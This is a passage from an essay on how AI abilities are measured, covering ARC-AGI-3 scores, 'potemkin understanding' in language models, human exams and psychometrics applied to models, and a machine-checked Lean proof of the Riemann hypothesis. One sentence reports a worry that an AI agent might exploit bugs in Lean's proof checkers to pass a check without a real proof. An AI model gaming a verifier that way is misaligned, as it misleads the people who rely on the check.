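An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. An AI that matches the baseline on every level except the third, where it takes twice as many actions, therefore scores

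(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 1) / 15 = 85%

If it completes only the first four levels, it can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it takes.

The ARC-AGI-3 baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed that level on their first try. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation originally used the second-best player's count, but one lucky choice early in a level could make that standard unreasonable.

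The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each one. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%), so a typical person would score well below 100%. The baseline also leaves out anyone who failed to complete the level, so it is a stricter standard than average human play.

At the launch, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. By July 2026 the best official score was 7.78%, which *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

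ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Across settings that allowed different amounts of reasoning, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the second. This suggests that Astra lost most of its points in the standard set-up because it lost track of earlier work, rather than because it couldn't work out the games.

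OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two features had a large effect on GPT-5.6's scores. The second set-up seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people don't have to write down everything they want to remember after each move. The foundation nevertheless thinks a future general AI should manage under the standard conditions, and it reports both scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% in the second set-up by December 2026.

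### Whether efficiency can stand in for human-likeness

With its history preserved and its reasoning set to the maximum, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. In a comment OpenAI published with the model's release, an outside tester described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That is a reasonable description of the score, but it doesn't mean Astra plays as people do.

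Counting actions does rule out some methods. In a 2025 preview competition, the two best programs searched for a winning combination by trying as many moves as they could. The winner scored 12.58%. ARC-AGI-3's designers also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. A system that finishes new games in fewer moves than most people is very unlikely to be guessing, and it must have learned enough from a few moves to predict the effect of others. Action counts are thus a limited form of response-process evidence.

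Action counts can't show what a system does between moves, because ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning or tool use as actions. Suppose two players have each worked out the rules of a maze after 15 moves. One pictures a likely route and follows it. The other writes a program that tries a million routes in a simulated copy of the maze, then follows the shortest. If both routes are 20 moves long, both players have used 35 actions, even though no person could do what the second player did.

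Astra did something similar in a separate test where ARC Prize let it run programs. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle fights and a third to predict the patrols. Zeng and colleagues built their own system on this approach. In it, a model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks them against what happens, and plans inside the program. They report that it scored about 99% on the public games with Anthropic's models. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 95.35%, compared with 13.33% for the same model without it. The systems used very few moves, but someone who holds the human-likeness view could hardly accept these scores as evidence of a human-like process.

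Efficiency also depends on which resource is counted. The designers count actions because they can do so in the same way for people and machines. Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game they attempted. Measured by cost, people were more than 25 times as efficient.

If human-likeness were the aim, using half as many actions as people would count against Astra. A similar pattern of behaviour would be better evidence. Researchers could use the foundation's published move-by-move records of people playing the public games to check whether Astra tries the same things first, slows down on the same levels and makes the same wrong guesses about the goal. Psychologists studying mental rotation similarly learned much more from how response times grew with the angle than from the average time.

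Efficiency is more useful to someone who holds the generality view, because learning an unfamiliar game quickly requires a method that works beyond the moves already tried. This argument depends on the games being unfamiliar. The private games are secret, but a developer could train a model on large numbers of similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with the earlier puzzles. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real tasks don't. ARC Prize mentions these limits and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

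Astra's notes, which give some idea of its process, are in a compact code it devised for the games. In one game it recorded the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colour numbers of two moving parts. In another it noted its turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west. Most people would not write notes like these, but they describe objects, positions and movements, which are closer to core knowledge than some of the rules o3 gave for ConceptARC. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI systems need symbolic models of the world, welcomed this, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

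ARC Prize gives examples of Astra's notes but does not classify them the way Beger and colleagues classified rules, so it is unclear how often the notes captured the rules the designers intended. In the examples, Astra uses colour numbers as names for objects, whereas Gemini treated them as amounts in its rule about removing shapes. If Astra always uses them as names, it should play just as well when the colours are renumbered.

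## Exams written for people

The designers of ARC wrote its puzzles for machines as well as people, but many other benchmarks reuse exams written only for people, such as the SAT, medical exams and the Advanced Placement exams that American school students take for university credit. Examiners know how students tend to go wrong and write questions to catch those mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this makes the exams unreliable for language models, because a model may make mistakes that students don't make and the questions don't check for.

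### Keystone questions

Mancoridis and colleagues begin their argument with what it means to understand a concept. Someone who understands "haiku" can tell which poems are haikus, while someone who wrongly thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake repeatedly. They call a complete set of such judgments an interpretation, which is formally a function f that assigns 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid) to every string of text relevant to the concept. Only one interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have.

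Leap years make a simple example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, but years ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. Suppose an examiner can ask about only four years, and that people always follow one of the first three rules in this table.

| Rule | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | no | yes | no | yes |
| Every fourth year | no | yes | yes | yes |
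| Every fourth year, but never one ending in 00 | no | yes | no | no |
| Only years that divide by 400 | no | no | no | yes |

The examiner needs two questions to find out whether a person knows the correct rule. Asking about 1900 exposes the people who think every fourth year is a leap year, and asking about 2000 exposes the people who think no year ending in 00 is. The other two questions are useless because everyone gets them right.

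The years 1900 and 2000 form what Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone set, a minimal set of questions S such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*.

Suppose a model follows the rule in the last row, which no person believes. It gets both keystone questions right but answers that 2024 was not a leap year. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages. A model has it if it answers every question in a keystone set correctly without having the correct interpretation.

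### Whether the mistakes have to be human ones

The paper's formal result is that keystones are a valid test for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do (F_l = F_h). This doesn't support the stronger claim that exams are valid only if that condition holds.

Imagine a model that has either the correct rule or the belief that every year is a leap year. No person holds that belief, so the two sets differ. But the model will say yes to 1900 if it has the wrong rule, and the two-question exam will catch it. What the exam needs is that no wrong interpretation open to the model passes the chosen questions:

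for every f in F_l, if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

This condition is the definition of a keystone set, with the model's interpretations replacing people's. If an exam fails the condition, the examiner can add questions. For example, also asking about 2024 would expose the model that accepts only years divisible by 400 as leap years.

Equality is also an unworkable standard if F_l covers every possible language model, as it does in the paper. A developer could train a model to apply almost any leap-year rule, so the sets would differ. Nobody could then use the result to defend any exam for any model, even a model that applied the correct rule. An examiner can reasonably ignore interpretations that the model being tested is very unlikely to have.

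Some restriction is still necessary. If an exam uses five of 30 possible questions, a system could answer all five correctly and still have any of more than 33 million patterns of mistakes on the other 25. Examiners can ignore nearly all of these patterns when testing people because they have marked students' work for generations. They have no comparable record of a new model's mistakes, which is the best reason to care whether it makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. If it does, examiners can reuse what they already know.

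Another approach is to draw questions at random, as in Shieber's argument about the Turing test. The calendar repeats every 400 years, and the rule "only years divisible by 400 are leap years" is wrong for 96 of them, or 24%. A model that followed it would have about a one in a million chance of getting 50 randomly chosen years right. "Every fourth year" is wrong for only three years in 400, so a person who believed it would pass the same test 69% of the time. An exam for models could combine random questions, which catch strange rules that fail often, with keystones, which catch familiar misconceptions that rarely produce wrong answers.

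The framework also depends less on process than its conclusion suggests. An interpretation is only a list of verdicts, so two systems that agree on every example have the same interpretation, however they reach it. If Block's giant table held the right verdict on every string, it would count as understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues want the pattern of errors to be human because that would let an examiner draw inferences about further answers.

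### Concepts that models could define but not use

To find out how common potemkins are, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. The models gave correct definitions in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%).

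The researchers then gave the models three kinds of task. In classification, a model had to determine whether an example fitted the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). In generation, it wrote an example that met extra conditions. In editing, it changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, GPT-4o answered that it didn't.

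When models had defined a concept correctly, they misclassified an average of about 27% of examples and failed an average of 40% of generation tasks and 40% of editing tasks. The researchers reported the classification failure rate as 0.55 because they doubled it so that random guessing, which gets half the examples wrong, would score 1.

The overall rates hide large differences between subjects. The table averages the published rates for the seven models and undoes the doubling.

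| Subject | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory has the best classification figure and by far the worst generation figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified about 82% of the game-theory examples correctly but failed every generation task. Some of those tasks were fiddly enough that someone could understand the concept and still get them wrong. Pareto optimality, for example, describes an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing. To generate an example, a model had to fill a three-by-three table with two players' payoffs so that it had a specified number of such outcomes and no number appeared twice. Each model had only one attempt per concept, so the generation figures come from small samples.

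Psychological biases show the reverse pattern, and the marking may be partly responsible. For classification, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a particular bias, such as naive cynicism, and the majority verdict became the right answer. Psychologists could easily disagree about some of these posts, and a model that sided with the minority would be marked as failing to apply a concept it had defined.

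### Nobody gave people the test

People wrote many of the examples and judged many of the answers, but no group of people took the test. That is a serious gap in a study whose main claim is that models fail in ways people don't. If people who could define naive cynicism also misjudged a third of the Reddit posts, the models' errors on those posts would look ordinary.

Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that the tasks might be too hard for people. They replied with examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, such as the failed rhyme. The examples convincingly show that some failures are unlike a person's. But the researchers selected them to make this point, so the examples don't show how many of the failures in the 40% are of this kind.

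Students also memorise definitions they can't use. Teachers will have met students who can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one in a table of payoffs. If so, F_h includes people who give a correct definition but interpret it wrongly, and a definition alone isn't a keystone even for people. The researchers partly accept this, noting that we might not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until we have seen them apply it a few times.

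They answered with a simulation in which a model passed only if it gave a correct definition and classified several examples correctly. They then checked whether it would get ten more examples right. Adding questions to the keystone produced only modest gains. This is a reasonable reply, but requiring ten right answers is strict. Someone who made random slips on 5% of examples would get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

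Researchers could settle much of this by asking a few hundred students to define the 32 concepts, then giving the same tasks to those who defined them correctly. The students would probably do better than these models at rhyming, but their performance on the payoff tables is much harder to predict.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that applies a concept wrongly may have a consistent but mistaken rule, or no stable rule. To tell these apart, the researchers asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether its own examples fit the concept. The published rates are doubled; without the doubling, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. Rates ranged from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself on 52% of its game-theory examples, slightly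 more often than random answers would.

This fits poorly with the theory of keystones, which assigns each system one fixed interpretation. If a model's verdict on the same example changes between conversations, a correct answer to a keystone question is weak evidence even that the model would answer it correctly again.

The researchers also built a procedure that needs no human markers. They took questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects. When a model answered one correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and write a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model marked the answers, and the researchers counted each mark that differed from the expected one.

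In one case, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they are third cousins. But when Claude marked this answer, it disagreed.

The average rate was 0.62, again doubled, so about 31% of the marks were not the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins because the procedure misses any wrong answer that the model marks as right. But the procedure can also overcount. If a model tries to spoil an answer, accidentally leaves it correct, and then marks it as correct, that mark counts against the model, even though its only mistake was failing to spoil the answer. A lower bound on how often a model goes wrong would also have to start from the 31% rather than the doubled rate.

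The two automatic measures rank the models' understanding differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst at recognising its own examples but had the lowest rate on the second procedure. o3-mini was the best of all nine models on the first measure but had an above-average rate on the second. The two sets of published rates correlate at about −0.5. That could be chance with so few models, and the two procedures used different concepts. Still, Cronbach and Meehl would have expected two tests of misunderstanding to correlate positively, and these show no sign of that.

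### Whether newer models still do this

These models are old by late-2026 standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones, so the failure rates shouldn't be quoted as facts about language models in general. The formal argument doesn't depend on those rates, since it concerns what a pass would prove about any model.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people should find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that are not steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single prompts right, but on average they got all four prompts in a family right only 85.8% of the time.

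Most of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that gets each prompt right 96% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get all four right 85% of the time, and one that is right 98% of the time will do so 92% of the time. If the models completely misunderstood a few tasks and understood the rest, their errors would cluster in the same families, and the share of perfect families would be closer to 96%. The published averages therefore look more like the result of occasional slips than of a few firmly held misconceptions.

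Kelly and colleagues also found that 73% of the wrong answers came from problems of visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A model that miscounts steaming mugs probably hasn't misunderstood counting. So the strongest models now rarely fail on simple tasks, but that doesn't show that they can use every concept they can define, and the test didn't include definitions.

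### From an exam to a job

The stakes are higher for professional exams, because a pass is supposed to be evidence that someone can do work the exam doesn't include. A written exam can't test whether a doctor listens to patients or notices that one has become worse overnight. Examiners can leave these skills out because candidates normally learn them in the same years, and often in the same hospitals, as the facts the exam tests.

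In a hypothetical group of 100 candidates, 80 have both book knowledge and practical skill, 16 have neither, two have only the knowledge and two have only the skill. An exam that tests only knowledge will pass 82 of them, and 80 of those 82 (98%) will also have the skill. Passing predicts skill very well here, but that depends entirely on how the candidates acquired their knowledge. In a group where knowledge and practical skill were unrelated, a pass would not help predict skill.

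A language model can learn the textbooks without ever having been on a ward, so its pass doesn't carry the same implication as a student's. As with Kim's jade, a record built on one kind of case may not extend to another. Even if the model answered every question by exactly the reasoning a good student would use, the examiner would still have no grounds to assume it had the skills that usually come with a student's knowledge.

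How strong the evidence from an exam score is depends on the job, though. If a hospital wants a model to answer written questions from doctors, the exam resembles the work fairly closely, so a high score is direct evidence that the model can do it. The score is much weaker evidence that the model could look after patients.

In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo (2026) tested models on Spain's January 2026 exams for entry to specialty training. The exams covered medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, with 839 valid questions in all. The study tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three sizes of Claude 4.5, each with two kinds of prompt. The best of these twelve configurations got 94.8% of the questions right.

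Guessing from surface features of the questions doesn't explain that score. A program that used only those features got 34.4%, about the same as always picking the longest answer. The models did worse on questions with images, even when they were given the images. For a model that got 95% of the other questions right, the published odds ratios would imply a score of about 86% on the image questions with the images and 68% without them. By that rough estimate, the models could answer many image questions from the text alone, which depends on how the questions were written as well as on the models' ability.

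García-Hidalgo also compared which questions people and models found hard. The share of candidates who got a question right correlated at 0.40 with the share of configurations that did. For comparison, García-Hidalgo simulated models that resembled people except that they were uniformly better. Even these would have produced a correlation of only 0.63, presumably because all twelve configurations got the same roughly 80% of questions right, and those questions can't be ranked by difficulty for the models. The actual correlation was well below 0.63, so the models differed from the candidates in more than overall ability.

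The models' errors didn't look especially human either. Across 672 wrong answers, they chose the wrong option most popular with people about as often as a baseline that accounted for how plausible each option was. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the condition that Mancoridis and colleagues set, and it gives little evidence that the models meet it. That doesn't mean the models misunderstand medicine, since a model that is right 95% of the time may make its few mistakes on different questions than people do.

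García-Hidalgo states that the results don't establish clinical performance. Researchers would have to compare many models' exam scores with how well the same models did clinical work. The exam may be too easy to help much with this, because the strongest configurations all scored near the top, and scores that barely differ can't predict which models will do better on a ward. The study used one year's exam papers and ran each configuration once.

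### Whether scores mean the same for people and models

A different order of difficulty changes what an examiner can infer from a total score. Suppose 90% of candidates correctly answer a question about basic dosage and 30% correctly answer one about a rare disease. The examiner can infer that a candidate who gets the rare disease question right almost certainly knows the dosage too. If models find the rare disease question easy and the dosage question hard, the examiner can't infer the same about a model.

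*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes this objection more generally. Test designers estimate each question's difficulty, and its link to the ability being tested, from the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A model doesn't belong to that population, so the estimates needn't apply to it. The paper adds that the ability itself may not carry over to models, since psychologists worked out what to measure by studying people with bodies and social lives. It concludes that developers need tests designed for AI. That conclusion seems too broad for exams whose questions are a sample of the work, but it is right about scores that examiners interpret by comparison with other people.

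Examiners use a method called differential item functioning to find questions that work differently for two groups. It compares members of each group who have the same overall ability. If 80% of people with a total score of 30 get question 12 right, but only 40% of chatbots with the same total do, the question works differently for chatbots. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, applies the method to educational tests so that teachers can take account of what chatbots are good and bad at. The questions found this way would also be good candidates for a keystone set designed for models, since their difficulty for people is a poor guide to their difficulty for models.

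Psychologists can also look for patterns across whole tests. People's answers to related questions tend to go together, and a few underlying factors account for much of the variation. In language models, the most studied case is personality questionnaires, where the human pattern has mostly failed to appear. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two established questionnaires to three models. They found that the questionnaires didn't validly measure similar traits in the models, and suggested that the models might not have those traits at all.

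A model's scores can shift substantially when researchers reword the prompt or change the model's later training, according to evidence cited in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026). *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a study of 56 models, attributes much of what looks like personality to response bias. For example, a model that tends to agree with questionnaire statements may accept both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The bias largely persisted across models of different sizes and designs.

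These studies used questionnaires, and a habit of agreeing does less damage on an exam, which has right answers. But the studies suggest that a test which separates people by some trait may not separate models by the same trait.

The main complication in measuring models' abilities is that models differ in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used results from a public leaderboard of language models to compare ways of inferring abilities from benchmark scores. The standard method from psychology produced one dominant factor. Psychologists might call such a factor general ability if they found it in people, but in the models it seemed mostly to reflect the number of parameters, which has no equivalent in samples of people.

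Four imaginary models show how this happens.

| Model | Vocabulary score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 30 | 40 |
| Small B | 40 | 30 |
| Large C | 80 | 90 |
| Large D | 90 | 80 |

Within each pair of same-sized models, the one with the better vocabulary score is worse at arithmetic, even though the two scores correlate at 0.92 across all four models. That overall correlation suggests a single ability behind both scores, which would mislead someone choosing between two large models.

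Linguists have a similar dispute about tests of grammar. Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, argues that tests designed to probe people's linguistic competence can't support claims about competence in models, because models learn language by other mechanisms. She compares this to birds and aeroplanes, which both fly but in fundamentally different ways. She accepts tests of what models do with language. The comparison is a good reason not to test aeroplanes as if they were birds, and engineers worked out how to test aeroplanes by studying aeroplanes. But it is a strange way to argue that a competence is missing, since aeroplanes can fly.

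Kearns takes a similar approach to benchmarks. His statistical model treats an AI model's size as influencing its abilities, and its abilities as influencing its scores, while allowing for measurement error. It fitted the leaderboard results better than the standard psychological method, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than a method based on how performance grows with scale. It requires a large record of how AI models have performed, but it doesn't assume that they reason as people do. That record consists of results from other benchmarks, so linking an exam to medical practice would require a similar record of performance in clinical work.

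## A machine-checked proof that people cannot yet read

A hospital cares about a doctor's exam result because it helps predict how well the doctor will do work the exam doesn't cover. A mathematical proof is useful even if it predicts nothing about its author, because anyone can use a theorem once it has been proved. In November 2026, a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics, but nobody has read the whole proof. It is the strongest case for the outcome view, though it supports a narrower claim than "the model can do mathematics".

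### The hypothesis and the proof

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how far the prime numbers stray from their expected pattern. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates about 130 more than that. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for the primes up to x is always less than

√x × ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards, where ln is the natural logarithm. At one million, this limit is about 550. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. In that form, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it places all the function's "non-trivial" zeros on a single line. A computer can confirm as many cases as anyone has time for, but infinitely many will remain.

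On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it without a paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, wrote in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

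Reading the code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The proof also has a version in ordinary language, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it runs to 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke.

In *Re: Riemann*, Borretti (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

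### What a proof checker verifies

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert gave a definition of proof that a machine can apply. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) describes such a proof as a list of formal statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement B must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, A and "if A, then B". Lean's rules are richer, but a checker works on the same principle, going through the proof and rejecting it if any step breaks the rules.

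The checker takes only the finished proof as input, so its verdict cannot depend on whether the author found a step by insight, by trying a million alternatives or by copying it from a book.

A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But whole numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement trivial to prove is more dangerous. This would happen if someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, because no such n exists.

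Lean code may also prove less than the accompanying paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 whose code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem.

Number theorists and Lean experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's code. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that his code proves exactly that statement.

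The checking program could itself have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, and a worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do so without being asked. An author's methods could affect the verdict only in this way, and the remedy is to check the proof again with different software. The communities ran several checkers, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein, in which an independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

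Human referees rarely reach that level of certainty. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. His proof relied on large computer calculations. According to Riehl in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, a panel of 12 referees said after four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. The conjecture now has a formal proof too.

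A proof written in a familiar style can also be wrong. At the same time as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo released his own claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page text he wrote without AI. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and a crucial step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

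AI proofs tend to differ from human ones. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares the earlier results that proofs cite, and finds nearly twice as much similarity between two AI proofs as between an AI proof and a human one. The gap is more likely to appear in more complex proofs. Someone who holds the human-likeness view might therefore doubt that the models reason mathematically, but the difference gives no reason to doubt a theorem whose proof has been machine-checked.

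### Judging a system by its results

In the position paper *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) defended the outcome view for AI in general. They proposed a scale for progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. Their first principle is to focus on capabilities instead of processes, so a system doesn't have to think or understand as people do. They argue that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world. The scale still compares machines with people. Its "competent" level, for example, means doing at least as well as the median skilled adult. In a footnote, they allow that better methods for looking inside models may one day make measures of process relevant, so their principle rests partly on what researchers could measure in 2023.

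The Riemann proof supports a stronger argument. Suppose Claude turned out to have found the proof by some absurd process, such as treating prime numbers as characters in a novel. The code would be the same, and every checker would still accept it. Anyone who objects to the process must therefore be disputing some claim other than the truth of the theorem.

This argument depends on a checker that examines the whole result. Nobody has such a program for a diagnosis or a business plan, so users have to rely on the system's past results. They then also need to know what the system is capable of.

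In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of conditions, including the wording of the prompt, under which, across many questions, the model succeeds at X if its output is best explained as directed at X.

They add the condition about trying because a right answer can be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57 without adding anything. To detect this, an examiner makes one change to the question that alters the correct answer and another that doesn't. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the symbol. The condition also protects a model from being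 failed unfairly for refusing to answer, because a refusal isn't an attempt.

Harding and Sharadin's other example is Kevin, who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised the vases in the test, or he may be sorting them by condition because the forgeries in that collection happen to be battered. Testing him on a battered Ming vase would reveal that he was sorting by condition. But if his rule gave the right answer for every vase, they think it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries by using it.

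Their account is therefore close to the generality view. It requires success on questions that the examiner might have asked but didn't, and it doesn't require a human process. They concede that their test can't separate two abilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. They suspect that truly understanding language and being sensitive to which words occur together may be such a pair, and say that researchers may have to look inside the model to tell which it has.

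### From one theorem to an ability

One valid proof is enough to establish a theorem, but it is weak evidence of an ability to prove others. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random. It has a tiny chance of producing a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would establish the hypothesis even though UNIFORM cannot do mathematics.

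Although Claude's proof was obviously not luck of that kind, its success rate on comparable problems could still be low. A system with a 2% chance of solving any given famous problem has an 87% chance of solving at least one if it tries a hundred. If its developer announces only the success, outsiders can't distinguish it from a system that solves half of them. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that most public evidence about AI and mathematics has this defect. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much people helped or how much computing they used.

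Anthropic reports that Claude had earlier failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, though the attempt produced a new partial result. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, this doesn't show that Claude lacked the ability, since success under some other set of conditions would be enough to count as having it. But the conditions that worked included Alpöge, who chose the ideas to combine. The direct evidence is therefore about what an expert can prove with Claude, not what Claude can prove alone.

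Repeating the task wouldn't help much, because the proof is now public and a later model might have memorized it. Examiners need new problems, chosen before anyone knows which ones the system can solve. The First Proof project, which Tao describes, comes close to this. Mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Experts then refereed the answers of four AI systems available in May 2026. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revision.

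That is much better evidence of a general ability than a single theorem, although one system may not have solved all seven. Ten problems also leave a wide margin of error. If they were a random sample of research problems, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

A low success rate matters less in mathematics than in most work. If a system proves only one theorem in fifty attempts, a checker can discard the 49 failures, and the user ends up with a theorem that is as certain as any other, even though the system is unreliable. A hospital couldn't use a model that made one good diagnosis in fifty, because nobody could pick out the good one as easily.

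### Who understands the proof

Knowing that a theorem is true is different from understanding why. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that people understand a result once they have grasped the idea behind it well enough to work it out again themselves. If someone tells him that 131 times 137 is four million, he doesn't need a calculator to know they are wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is never even.

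Nobody has yet offered a comparable reason for the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett quotes Buzzard's comment after the proof came out: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

A good test of understanding the proof is whether someone can explain its plan, say what each assumption is for and predict what would fail without it. By late November 2026, people had made a start on understanding it. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page guide, which derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two supporting estimates, but the inequality depends on thirteen further statements that the guide doesn't prove. McBurnett reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic also worked with Claude to rewrite the code in about 300,000 lines, and that Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account that specifies which steps it takes on trust.

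It is less clear whether Claude understands the proof. According to an essay in Boston Review, philosophers disagree about what mathematical understanding is. Some think it means reconstructing the plan behind a proof, while others think it means having the abilities needed to reason successfully. Examiners could test a model for such abilities by asking it new questions about the proof. Claude helped shorten and explain the proof, which is some evidence that it has these abilities, but people directed that work. If understanding also requires an inner grasp that doesn't affect the answers, no such test could detect it.

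### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

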